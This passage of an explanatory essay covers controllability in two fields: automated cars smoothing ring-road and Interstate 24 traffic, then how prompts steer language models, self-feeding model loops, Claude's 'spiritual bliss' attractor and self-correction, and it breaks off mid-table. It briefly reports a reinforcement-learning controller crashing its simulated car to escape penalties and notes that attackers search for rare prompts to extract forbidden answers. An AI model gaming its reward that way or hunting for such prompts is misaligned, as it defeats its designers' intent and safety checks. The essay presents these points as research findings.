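Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked what any controller could achieve on such a ring. They number the cars from 1 to n, so that each follows the car with the next lower number and car 1 follows car n. Let s_i and v_i be the deviations of car i's gap and speed from their values in steady traffic. For small deviations, each human-driven car obeys

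ds_i/dt = v_(i−1) − v_i
dv_i/dt = a1 s_i − a2 v_i + a3 v_(i−1),

where a1, a2 and a3 describe how the driver responds. The gap equation also holds for car 1, the automated one, but its acceleration is the control input u.

Adding up the n gap equations gives

d(s_1 + … + s_n)/dt = (v_n − v_1) + (v_1 − v_2) + … + (v_(n−1) − v_n) = 0.

In the sum of the gaps' rates of change, each car's speed is added once and subtracted once, so the sum of the gaps stays constant whatever the automated car does. This sum is the part of the motion that the automated car cannot control, because the length of the ring is fixed.

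The system has 2n state variables, and Kalman's matrix has rank 2n − 1 except when the drivers' coefficients satisfy a1 = a3(a2 − a3). The rank then drops to n, but the additional motions that the input cannot reach die out by themselves. So although the ring is "not completely controllable", in the usual case the only states the input cannot reach in the linear model are those that would need a road of a different length.

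Unlike the identical pair in the first section, the identical drivers do not prevent control, because the input passes from car to car and affects each one differently.

Zheng and colleagues call the ring stabilisable in the weaker sense, which only requires the unsteerable motion to stay bounded. The sum of the gaps never decays, so the designer has to choose target gaps that add up to the length of the ring. Otherwise, the traffic will settle at a speed other than the intended one.

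In one of the paper's simulations, 20 cars, one of them automated, share a 400-metre ring. With equal spacings of 20 metres, the traffic moves at 15 m/s. To reach 16 m/s, the human drivers need about 20.6 metres each, which leaves about 7.9 metres for the automated car. It then follows half a second behind the car ahead, in a model that ignores the length of the cars. The paper presents this as a 6% gain in speed from 5% automated vehicles. The calculation is correct, but few engineers would accept such a short distance on a real road. Even with no space in front of the automated car, the speed could not exceed about 16.7 m/s.

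The theorem also holds for any number of cars, but that doesn't mean the control effort is practical for any number. In the simulations, one automated car could settle traffic of about 20 human-driven cars within 30 seconds. Using two automated cars roughly halved the time and the control effort each one needed. The design assumes that the automated car knows the gap and speed of every other car and that drivers react without delay.

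Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) proved in *Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed Traffic Flow* that traffic on a ring road with one automated car is stabilisable, under a mild condition, even when the human drivers differ from one another. They also designed controllers that use information from only some of the cars. The proof covers only small deviations from steady traffic, but simulations with nonlinear driver models gave similar results.

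### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

From 14 to 18 November 2022, a group of universities and car manufacturers tested wave smoothing with 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central program, the Speed Planner, sent target speeds to the cars. A controller in each car combined the target with the car's own measurements.

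The central program worked with incomplete information. A commercial traffic service supplied average speeds for road segments about half a mile long, but the data arrived about three minutes late and did not separate the lanes. The test cars reported their speed and position every second. The program used both sources to estimate the current traffic and smooth the target speeds along the road.

Most of the cars ran a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues trained it in a one-lane simulator (*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, 2024). The first car replayed a speed pattern recorded on Interstate 24, the car with the controller came second, and 24 simulated human drivers followed.

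The reward was difficult to choose. The first version penalised fuel use and strong acceleration, and the controller crashed its simulated car to avoid further penalties. With the second, some controllers saved fuel for their own car but not for the traffic as a whole. The team then rewarded low fuel use across the automated car and all 24 cars behind it, and gave the controller a longer horizon and more information. The simulated traffic travelled 20% farther per unit of fuel, but the controller kept the largest gap it was allowed to, so the next version also penalised gaps.

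The final controller changed the speed and gap settings of the car's factory cruise control by sending the same signals as the steering-wheel buttons. It did not operate the accelerator or brakes itself. It received data on whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not on how far away that car was. Jang and colleagues accepted less control over each car because this allowed them to use almost 100 cars instead of a few and kept the factory safety functions active. Their controller therefore adjusted another controller, of a kind that Gunter and colleagues had found to amplify disturbances.

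In simulation, the controller's effects depended strongly on the traffic. In a stop-and-go wave, the low-speed controller improved fuel economy by up to 23% and lowered average speed by about 2%. At a bottleneck, it raised throughput by up to 15%. In free-flowing traffic, it cut average speed by 28%, so the team used a separately trained controller above 60 mph.

These percentages were not measured on the road. For road measurements, the researchers had I-24 MOTION, a camera system that tracks every vehicle on part of the interstate. It has 276 cameras along 4.2 miles, according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), which uses the same cameras to assess a system that changes speed limits.

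Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used the camera data to study a single automated car running a hand-designed feedback rule in one of the four lanes during the test week. They found smaller oscillations over time and smaller differences in speed among vehicles. This is direct evidence that one car can smooth nearby traffic on an open road, but it does not establish how much fuel the whole fleet saved, and it provides little evidence about the learned controllers.

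A fleet-wide saving is also harder to measure than the effect on the ring, because traffic demand, weather and accidents differ from day to day and nobody can repeat the same rush hour without the automated cars. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) reports that Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, expected lower fuel use and steadier rides but said that the vehicles "will not eliminate congestion". *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) grew out of many later field experiments, in autumn 2025.

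### From the ring to the open road

On a circular road, the controlled car is both ahead of and behind every other car, and a wave that it only weakens comes back to it. Drivers react mainly to the car in front, so on an open road a controlled car can influence the traffic behind it but has little effect on the traffic ahead. It can absorb a wave that reaches it, but it cannot stop that wave from forming.

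Zheng and colleagues note that the ring corresponds to an endless straight road on which the same pattern of traffic repeats. Their result for one automated car among 20 therefore applies to a road where every twentieth car is automated, not to a long jam containing only one automated car.

On an open road, the sum of the gaps between cars is also no longer fixed. A controlled car can let the gap in front of it grow for miles, and traffic behind it will always be smooth if it drives slowly enough. A smaller spread of speeds is therefore an improvement only if throughput doesn't fall. The 28% loss of speed in the free-flow simulation is an example of this problem.

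With several lanes, other drivers can move into the gap that a controlled car needs as a buffer. The car must then brake to restore the gap, which can start a new wave. Stern and colleagues considered this the central challenge on freeways, though they noted that a car changing lanes also leaves a gap in its old lane, which can damp a wave there. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, a controller with information about all the cars needed a smaller maximum gap than FollowerStopper, but a car on a freeway rarely has that information.

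Drivers may also change their behaviour in response to the controlled car. They might follow it more closely out of impatience, overtake it or copy its steady speed. In the ring model, this would change the coefficients a1, a2 and a3, which the proof treats as fixed. The proof shows that a suitable controller exists for each set of coefficients, but not that one controller works for all of them. The optimal controller that Zheng and colleagues calculate has the regulator's large margins from the previous section, but these cover errors in how the automated car responds to its own commands, not errors in the model of the other drivers.

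The ring experiments could not test such reactions, since the drivers were not allowed to pass and were told not to guess when the automation was on. On Interstate 24, drivers were free to overtake, and Hayat and colleagues still measured smoother traffic, so any reactions to that one car did not cancel the effect. The test lasted only five days, so it cannot show how drivers would respond after months of sharing a road with many such cars.

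## Steering a language model by prompts

A controllability proof for the ring road can start from three coefficients that describe how a driver reacts to the car ahead. Nobody has a comparable equation for how a language model reacts to a sentence, so researchers have made assumptions about the model, looked for prompts that produce a chosen output, or sampled many conversations. Their results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the researchers define "reachable" differently.

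A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program chooses one and adds it to the text. With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same text always has the same continuation. Otherwise, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In both cases, the text so far is the state and the prompt is the control input.

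### Reaching any meaningful sentence

Plain reachability is trivial when a model samples its tokens at random, because every token has a probability above zero and so any sequence can follow any prompt. Most of these sequences are gibberish with a negligible probability. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) therefore restricts which sentences count as reachable and how probable they must be.

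Here, a sentence counts as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet, even if it is not true or sensible. The θ-reachable set contains the complete sentences that the model produces with probability at least θ. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some initial input makes the model produce it with probability close to 1 within a limited number of steps.

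Soatto and colleagues argue that a "well-trained" model is controllable in this sense. They define a model as well-trained if, for some θ above zero, its θ-reachable set contains only meaningful sentences. This limits what the model is likely to write but does not guarantee that it can write every meaningful sentence, since a model that always produced the same meaningful sentence would meet the definition.

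The missing part comes from the postulate that the model maps meanings to meanings almost one to one, so that every meaning has an input that leads to it. Sentences with the same meaning count as one here. Trying every input would in principle test the postulate, but there are far too many inputs to try.

Soatto and colleagues also prove two theorems about when a user can control the last ℓ tokens of a conversation in which the user and the model add tokens in turn. This control requires that changes to the earlier text can make the model produce any token in its vocabulary, even when the latest ℓ − 2 tokens are fixed.

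The sufficient condition is much stronger. Each choice of a single earlier token must lead the model to a different next token, whatever the rest of the text is. The user could then get any next token by choosing the right earlier one. Real models are unlikely to behave like this. If the text ends with "Paris is the capital of", for example, the user probably can't get every token in the vocabulary by changing one earlier word.

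The theorems therefore establish what controllability would require without showing that existing models have it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) says that the result rests on strong assumptions and that the probabilities may be negligible in practice. Soatto and colleagues call their own paper a provisional first attempt. They point out that an adversary could steer a controllable model to any meaning, but its designer could also steer it away from undesirable ones, much as a robot avoids obstacles.

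### Reaching one token with a short prompt

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences and studied what short prompts can make a model write. For the text "The capital of France is", the target "Rome" is reachable if some prompt placed before the text makes the model continue with "Rome". The model decodes greedily, meaning it always picks the most probable next token.

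Because long prompts take more computation, Bhargava and colleagues limit the prompt to k tokens. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of text-target pairs if prompts of at most k tokens can steer it from the text to the target in at least a share 1 − ε of the pairs. For instance, a model with k = 10 and ε = 0.03 can reach at least 97% of the targets with prompts of up to ten tokens.

They also proved that some outputs are out of reach for a self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Each token enters the layer as a vector, a list of numbers. At each position, the output is a weighted average of vectors calculated from all the tokens. If the prompt receives a share w of the total weight at some position, the output there is

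(1 − w)a + wb,

where a is the average over the given text and b is the average over the prompt. The prompt affects w and b but not a.

To produce a desired output, the prompt must cancel the part of a that is at right angles to that output. This is possible only if that part is no longer than w/(1 − w) times the length of b. The length of b cannot exceed some number B, which depends on the layer's weights and the size of the prompt's token vectors. The ratio w/(1 − w) is the weight on the prompt divided by the weight on the text, and each prompt token can add at most a fixed amount r to it.

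If the sideways part of a is longer than k × r × B, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. For example, with a sideways part of length 3, B = 1 and r = 0.5, every prompt of five tokens or fewer fails. The limit k × r × B grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so longer prompts are less restricted. The bound can prove only that an output is unreachable, since a prompt may fail even when the sideways part is within the limit. It also covers only one layer, while a language model stacks many layers with other operations in between.

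Bhargava and colleagues used a computer search to find prompts that make whole language models output a chosen next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In all three models, the search found a prompt of at most ten tokens that produced the correct next token in at least 97% of cases. For the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, it found one in at least 85% of cases.

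These are early results on models that are small by today's standards, and the output was always a single token. The 75 most likely tokens are only about 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536. On Falcon-7b, the search succeeded for only about 46% of targets drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Among the targets it reached, unlikely ones did not need noticeably longer prompts than likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

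All these percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

### Measuring what ordinary requests can reach

Users can learn little about the effect of ordinary requests from a prompt that a computer finds after a long search. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this effect by sampling conversations. The method requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings. It applies to any kind of input, including changes to the model's internal activity, but they tested it with prompts.

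One approach is to treat a dialogue as a control process. The opening text is the initial state, and the user's later messages are the control inputs. After each answer, a scoring program measures the property the user wants to control, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is the output of the control process.

A greedily decoded model gives at most one answer to each prompt, so a finite set of prompts cannot reach every score between 0 and 1. The next step is therefore to divide the possible scores into cells. With a tolerance of 0.1, the scale has ten cells, and the aim is to get a score in the right cell rather than an exact number.

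Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set of one opening by running many conversations from it, with user messages drawn from a chosen probability distribution, and recording which cells the scores fall into. They repeat this for other openings. The estimated controllable set consists of the cells reached from every opening tested.

**Runs for one opening.** The method ignores cells that come up with a probability below some threshold p, because finding them would take too long. If a cell has a probability of at least p, then m independent runs all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N cells, the probability of missing at least one such cell is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen failure probability δ_R, it is enough to have

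m ≥ log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p),

provided that m is also at least N. With 10 cells and p = δ_R = 0.05, this gives 104 runs. Cheng and colleagues checked this case by repeating the estimate 200 times for one model. The guarantee held, and about 40 runs would have been enough.

**Number of openings.** The α-controllable set contains the cells that at least a share 1 − α of all openings can reach. With α = 0.1, this means at least 90% of openings. If a cell falls short of that share, it survives an intersection over n random openings with a probability below (1 − α)ⁿ. Cheng and colleagues derive the requirement

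n ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α).

Here ε is the tolerated error from cells that the method wrongly keeps, with each cell weighted by the share of openings that can reach it. The probability of exceeding that error is δ_C. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the result is 56.9, so the method needs 57 openings.

The estimates for all 57 openings must be right at the same time, so 104 runs per opening would guarantee a joint confidence of only 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 0.05. Lowering the failure probability of each estimate from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the joint confidence to 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷ ≈ 0.90. This requires 180 runs per opening, only about 70% more, or 10,260 in all.

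These numbers do not depend on the size of the model or the length of the conversation, but they grow quickly with the number of cells. Three properties with ten cells each give 1,000 combinations, each with a probability of 0.001 if the answers are evenly spread. With p = 0.001, the method would need 13,809 runs per opening, or about 787,000 conversations. Cheng and colleagues recommend using few cells in such cases, for example only "safe" and "unsafe".

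The guarantee also covers only cells that the method wrongly includes, not those it wrongly drops. The method is certain to keep a cell only if every opening can reach it, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never wrongly drops one. A cell that 95% of openings can reach belongs to the 0.1-controllable set, but the probability that all 57 sampled openings can reach it is only 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. The intersection will therefore usually leave it out. An incomplete result shows that some openings fail, but not that more than 10% do.

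Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe a version that keeps only cells appearing for at least a share 1 − α of the sampled openings. This matches the definition better, but they use the same formula for the number of openings, and 57 openings are too few to distinguish a cell that 89% of openings can reach from one that 91% can reach.

### Formality, numbers and images

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. A fourth model wrote the openings, which were unrelated to the task. The user then asked for a story with a formality chosen at random between 0% and 100%. If the story's formality score was wrong, the model received an automatic message saying whether the story was too formal or too informal, with the requested and measured scores. The model could give up to five answers.

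Without examples in the first request, none of the three models covered the full range of formality within five answers, and all tended to write too formally. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, the controllable set of Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range. When the first request included five sample sentences of different formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth answer, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

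The examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than the feedback did. Their first answer after five examples covered more of the range than their fifth answer without examples. The opposite was true of SmolLM3-3B.

Coverage counts a cell no matter which request led to it, so Cheng and colleagues also measured the error between the requested and the actual score. For Qwen3-4B with five examples, the median error across openings was 0.09. Scores drawn uniformly at random would have an average error of 0.33.

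In Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompted without examples, coverage increased up to the largest model, while accuracy improved mainly among the smallest ones. Even the 14-billion-parameter model had an error of about 0.25, which is closer to the error of random scores than to the tolerance of 0.1.

Many conversations, especially those of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B after five examples, overshot the target even though the user's messages contained the exact error. The effect of a correction varied greatly between dialogues with Qwen3-4B. When the user requested 76.19%, the first story scored 64.04% and the second 76.31%. When the user requested 96.31%, the first story scored 99.72%, and four further attempts barely changed the score. The model kept rewording the end of the same sentence, and its fifth answer was identical to its second.

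In a linear feedback loop, an engineer could fix both problems by adjusting the strength of the correction. A user can tell a language model how large the error is, but cannot directly control how much the next answer changes.

In this dialogue, the answers near 99.7% were within the tolerance of 0.1, so the model reached the right cell without following the request precisely.

Results on other text tasks were hard to predict from the results on formality. The table gives the share of the target range that each model's controllable set covered, with five examples and up to five answers.

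| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |
| An even or odd number, as requested | Incomplete | Complete | Incomplete |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| An average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but not reliably from every opening, so its controllable set was incomplete. For long average word lengths, Qwen3-4B tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." Sampling tokens instead of decoding greedily made the models less accurate but did not change the overall pattern.

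The low percentages for word length are partly a result of the method. With a tolerance of 0.1 letters, the range from 2 to 10 has 80 cells. If the requests are spread evenly, a model that always follows the request lands in each cell 1.25% of the time, which is below the experiments' threshold of p = 0.05. The guarantee therefore does not establish whether a missing cell is reachable. On the formality task, such a model would land in each cell 10% of the time, so this problem does not arise.

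Image models had similar difficulties. Cheng and colleagues asked for 0 to 20 objects of one kind on a white background, across 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, with a typical correlation above 0.9, but its median error was about 3.5 objects. When asked for an object in a corner, the models often put it in the centre.

Colour saturation is the clearest case of a property that models can vary widely but users can't reliably control. The models FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the whole range from grey to fully saturated, but the correlation between the requested and the actual saturation was below 0.1. A user who needs a particular saturation would have to keep generating images until one happened to have it.

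### Why the results seem to disagree

Bhargava and colleagues found that very short prompts can make a model produce most of the likely next tokens and some of the least likely ones. Cheng and colleagues found that some models could not reliably write an informal sentence after five rounds of feedback, and both results can be true of the same model.

| | Soatto and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
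|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Any meaningful sentence | A chosen sequence of tokens, in practice one token | A cell of scores |
| Available inputs | Any initial input | Any prompt of at most k tokens | Messages from a chosen distribution |
| Condition for reaching the target | Some input gives a probability close to 1 | At least one prompt works | The distribution gives a probability of at least p |
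| Requirement for controllability | Every meaningful sentence | At least a share 1 − ε of the text-target pairs | At least a share 1 − α of openings, for each cell |

Suppose one in 10,000 prompts in some distribution leads to a certain output. The output is reachable under Bhargava and colleagues' definition, because some prompt produces it. But 180 random conversations have less than a 2% chance of producing it, so Cheng and colleagues' method would normally leave it out.

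In Cheng and colleagues' results, "unreachable" means unreachable with the chosen distribution of messages. In the formality experiment, this distribution consisted of one template filled in with different numbers, plus automatic feedback. Adding five examples changed this distribution without changing the model, and the controllable set of Gemma3-4B grew from about half the range to all of it. Cheng and colleagues also checked that the requested formality levels, including 0 and 1, were reachable with some input. They warn that their guarantees do not transfer to other inputs, openings or scoring programs.

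Amo Alonso and Pavone state the result more strongly, writing that "no admissible sequence of interventions" can move Gemma3-4B into the uncovered part of the range, and that such a certificate "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution". This goes beyond what the theorem proves. The bounds are distribution-free in that the same formula works for any distribution the tester chooses, but the set the tester obtains still depends on that choice.

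The more useful definition depends on who will write the prompts. A company that wants customers to be able to adjust the tone of a text should sample typical requests, because a strange ten-token prompt that works is of no use to customers. Such a sample provides little reassurance that an attacker can't obtain a forbidden answer, since the attacker will look for the rare prompts it misses.

### Larger models and several properties at once

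*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, including GPT-4.1, Llama3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, though these are still weaker than the best models of late 2026. The models rewrote a text according to requests such as "make this much more formal". Programs measured the text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request concerned three of these properties, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same.

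The steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested and the actual result, with each property measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The median error was 0.452 for Llama3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for random results. Larger models were better at judging how far to change a text, but they still made many unrequested changes. For Llama3.3-70B, the median size of the unrequested part was about 72% of the whole change. At that level, a text moves slightly farther in unrequested directions than in the requested one.

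Some of these side effects follow a pattern. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama3.3-70B to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. Requests to change both properties in the same direction had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.535 for requests to change them in opposite directions. This resembles the two identical components with a shared input, where the operator could move both states together but could not change the difference between them. In a language model, however, the properties only tend to change together.

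Repeated sampling shows that the models can produce answers closer to the request but rarely do so at the first attempt. Chang and colleagues had Llama3.1-8B, a much smaller model, write several versions of each text and kept the one closest to the request. With four versions, its median error fell to 0.404, below that of a single answer from GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of versions, up to the maximum of 128, reduced the error by at most 0.031. More detailed prompts made the size of the changes more accurate but left severe side effects.

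Training reduced steering error more than sampling did. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Llama3.1-8B for low steering error in a simpler task with only reading difficulty and formality. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while choosing the best of 128 answers from the untrained model gave 0.210. But the average share of unrequested change rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the untrained model had copied the original text verbatim in 13% of cases, which avoids unrequested changes but ignores the request.

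## Models that read their own or each other's output

A program can send each output of a model back as the next input, either to the same model or to a second one. In a steered dialogue, by contrast, a person reads each answer and chooses the next message. The result of the automatic exchange depends on the model, the standing instruction and the starting text.

### Settling, cycling and wandering

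Such a loop repeats one step, a(t+1) = F(a(t)). Here a(t) is the current text, and F inserts it into a fixed instruction and runs the model. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, turns each text into a point and calls the resulting sequence of points a trajectory. An attractor is a region that the loop settles into. Tacheny distinguishes three regimes:

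- **Settling:** from some step on, the trajectory stays in one region.
- **Cycling:** it keeps returning to the same few regions in turn.
- **Wandering:** it neither stays in a region nor returns to one regularly.

The latest text is the whole state only if the model sees nothing else. In a conversation between two models, each usually reads everything written so far, so the state is the full transcript. If a model samples its words at random, the same text can be followed by different texts, and a regime then describes what usually happens.

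Tacheny turned each text into a point using an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that those with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Raw similarity scores from these models are often high even for unrelated sentences, so Tacheny rescaled them to match human ratings. On the new scale, identical points score 1, and about 95% of the sentence pairs that people consider very similar score above 0.65.

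Tacheny then ran two loops of 50 steps on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." The instruction in one loop was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. In the other, it was to summarise the text and negate its main idea in an abstract way.

| Measure | Rewriting | Negating |
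|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting text | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable regions | One to five, depending on the permitted radius | None |
| Tacheny's classification | Settling | Wandering |

Tacheny concludes that the instruction determines the regime, since the model and the starting sentence were the same. The difference is large enough to make this convincing for these two instructions, but an experiment with one small model and one starting sentence cannot show how much the model matters.

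The rewriting loop also did not approach a single final sentence. Consecutive texts differed by about the same amount until the end. Tacheny reports that the stable regions became steadily tighter, but with the smallest radius, the last two regions were about twice as wide as the two before them. The loop stayed within a region, which is a weaker property than contraction. Testing for contraction would require starting from different sentences and checking whether the trajectories approach each other.

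### Distance between embeddings and difference in meaning

Tacheny printed every sentence, and most readers would say the negating loop cycles more than it wanders. From step 20 to step 50, the even-numbered sentences present reality or truth as subjective, fluid or chaotic, and the odd-numbered ones present it as fixed or orderly.

Tacheny's search for stable regions could not have found this cycle, because it requires consecutive texts to be similar. Even two fixed, dissimilar sentences that alternated forever would not count as a region. The embedding model places every text on a sphere of radius 1, so the loop cannot diverge without limit, although Tacheny's definition of wandering suggests that it can.

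In the rewriting loop, embedding similarity understates the change. The similarity to the starting text is 0.75, well within the range of close matches, but by step 50 the word "generations" had become "time zones" and the sentence had gained a claim about profound shared emotion.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, then looked for cycles by comparing each text with the one two steps earlier. They measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. One minus the average distance was 0.60 for Llama3-70B and 0.81 for GPT-4o, where 1 would mean the texts were identical.

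Even-numbered paraphrases resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, while consecutive ones differed more. This is better evidence of cycling than a high score, because a loop that repeated one sentence forever would also score 1. The pattern persisted when the team alternated between four models or picked one of four instructions at random. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reversibility, meaning that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is usually a good paraphrase of B. Translating back and forth produced similar cycles. Their program also kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which may have encouraged repetition.

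Repeated paraphrasing can therefore settle in meaning while its wording cycles. A claim about a loop's regime is incomplete unless it names the measure.

### Two Claude instances in conversation

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when two instances of Claude Opus 4 conversed with almost no instructions (for example, "You have complete freedom"), they soon discussed consciousness or their own existence in 90–100% of conversations. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

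A researcher who ran such experiments recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that the conversations ended in somewhat different places but went through the same phases.

Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of about 96 times. Some other averages are misleading. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725, about nine tenths of the total.

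Anthropic reports the 90–100% figure for the topic of consciousness and says only "most" for the later spiritual phase. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) overstates what Anthropic measured by applying the figure to the whole progression.

The model sometimes reached the attractor even when it had a task. In automated safety tests, some of which assigned harmful roles, about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. Giving the two instances the option to end their open conversation usually kept them out of the attractor without any change to the model, because they stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began.

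One possible explanation, which Ko and Geiping take from the writer Scott Alexander, is that each instance answers its partner's positive tone with a slightly stronger one. The tone would then build up from message to message, as braking does in a string-unstable line of cars, but nobody has measured this effect for Claude.

Later Claude models settled on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests with 200 conversations per model, reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). The Opus 4 figure is far below the earlier 90–100%, probably because it counts only each conversation's dominant topic. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that half of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and that 55% ended in coherent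 loops of comments about the exchange instead of bliss.

Other companies' models can also reach the spiritual phase. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached it within the first half of their dialogues with themselves and stayed there, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Claude model judged this by assigning each dialogue to one of six phases that lead up to this end state, so the scale would have been a poor fit for a dialogue that ended differently.

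### Pairing different models

Ko and Geiping studied more constrained conversations, in which two models debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. Some debates paired a model with itself, and others paired different models. To get each model's end points, Ko and Geiping embedded its final messages and subtracted the average for the topic.

When models debated themselves, the trajectories started close together and moved towards regions specific to each model. Ko and Geiping's separation score is weak evidence for this, though. It divides the mean squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and they interpret any value above 1 as separation. But the mean squared distance between two groups of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score is therefore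 always above 1, and two completely overlapping groups of equal spread would score 2. Half of the eight models scored below 2.

Repeated runs give better support, because debates with different random seeds ended in similar regions. Model-specific regions also appeared when both sides had neutral roles.

When different models debated each other, their end points were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. The reduction in distance ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some of this reduction may arise because two messages from one debate respond to the same arguments.

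The models did not influence each other equally. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way from its own end point towards its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. These figures may be too high, because a model whose end points vary a lot by chance also appears to move towards its partner. A separate measure, a judge model's rating of how much each message commented on the conversation itself, also suggests unequal influence. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation most when debating itself, and its partners did so more with Claude Haiku than when debating themselves.

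The models' end points moved toward each other, but also sideways, by about 0.8 times the distance between the two original end points. Closer embeddings did not always mean agreement. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral, but Grok's messages became similar to the other side's while its stance stayed firmly opposed.

### Repairing and breaking answers

Self-correction is a loop in which a model answers a question, criticises the answer and revises it, with results that can be measured. Each revision can correct a wrong answer or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

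Suppose a revision repairs a wrong answer with probability r and breaks a right one with probability b. If p(t) is the share of right answers after t revisions, then

p(t+1) = (1 − b)p(t) + r(1 − p(t)) = r + (1 − r − b)p(t).

Accuracy stops changing when repairs balance breakages, r(1 − p) = bp, which gives

p = r/(r + b).

Each revision multiplies the gap between accuracy and this level by 1 − r − b. Unless r and b are both 0 or both 1, this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, so repeated revision brings accuracy toward this level regardless of where it started.

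With r = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the long-run accuracy is 75% and the factor is 0.6. Over three revisions, accuracy rises from 0% to 30%, 48% and 58.8%, or falls from 100% to 90%, 84% and 80.4%. A model that starts at 90% loses six points in the first revision, although it is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one. Even at 75%, individual answers keep changing, and in every round 7.5% of all answers become wrong while another 7.5% become right.

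Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this model in different notation and tested it on eight language models and eight datasets. Using rates estimated from a single revision, they closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. They also chose Llama3-8B's initial answers to set its starting accuracy at values between 0% and 100%, and its accuracy approached the same level each time. In these tests, the language model saw only its latest answer.

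In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted repairs and breakages for 29 models with freely available weights. A single revision without outside information lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short texts), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The last column below applies the formula to four of Zhang's results.

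| Model and task | r | b | Accuracy before | After one revision | r/(r + b) |
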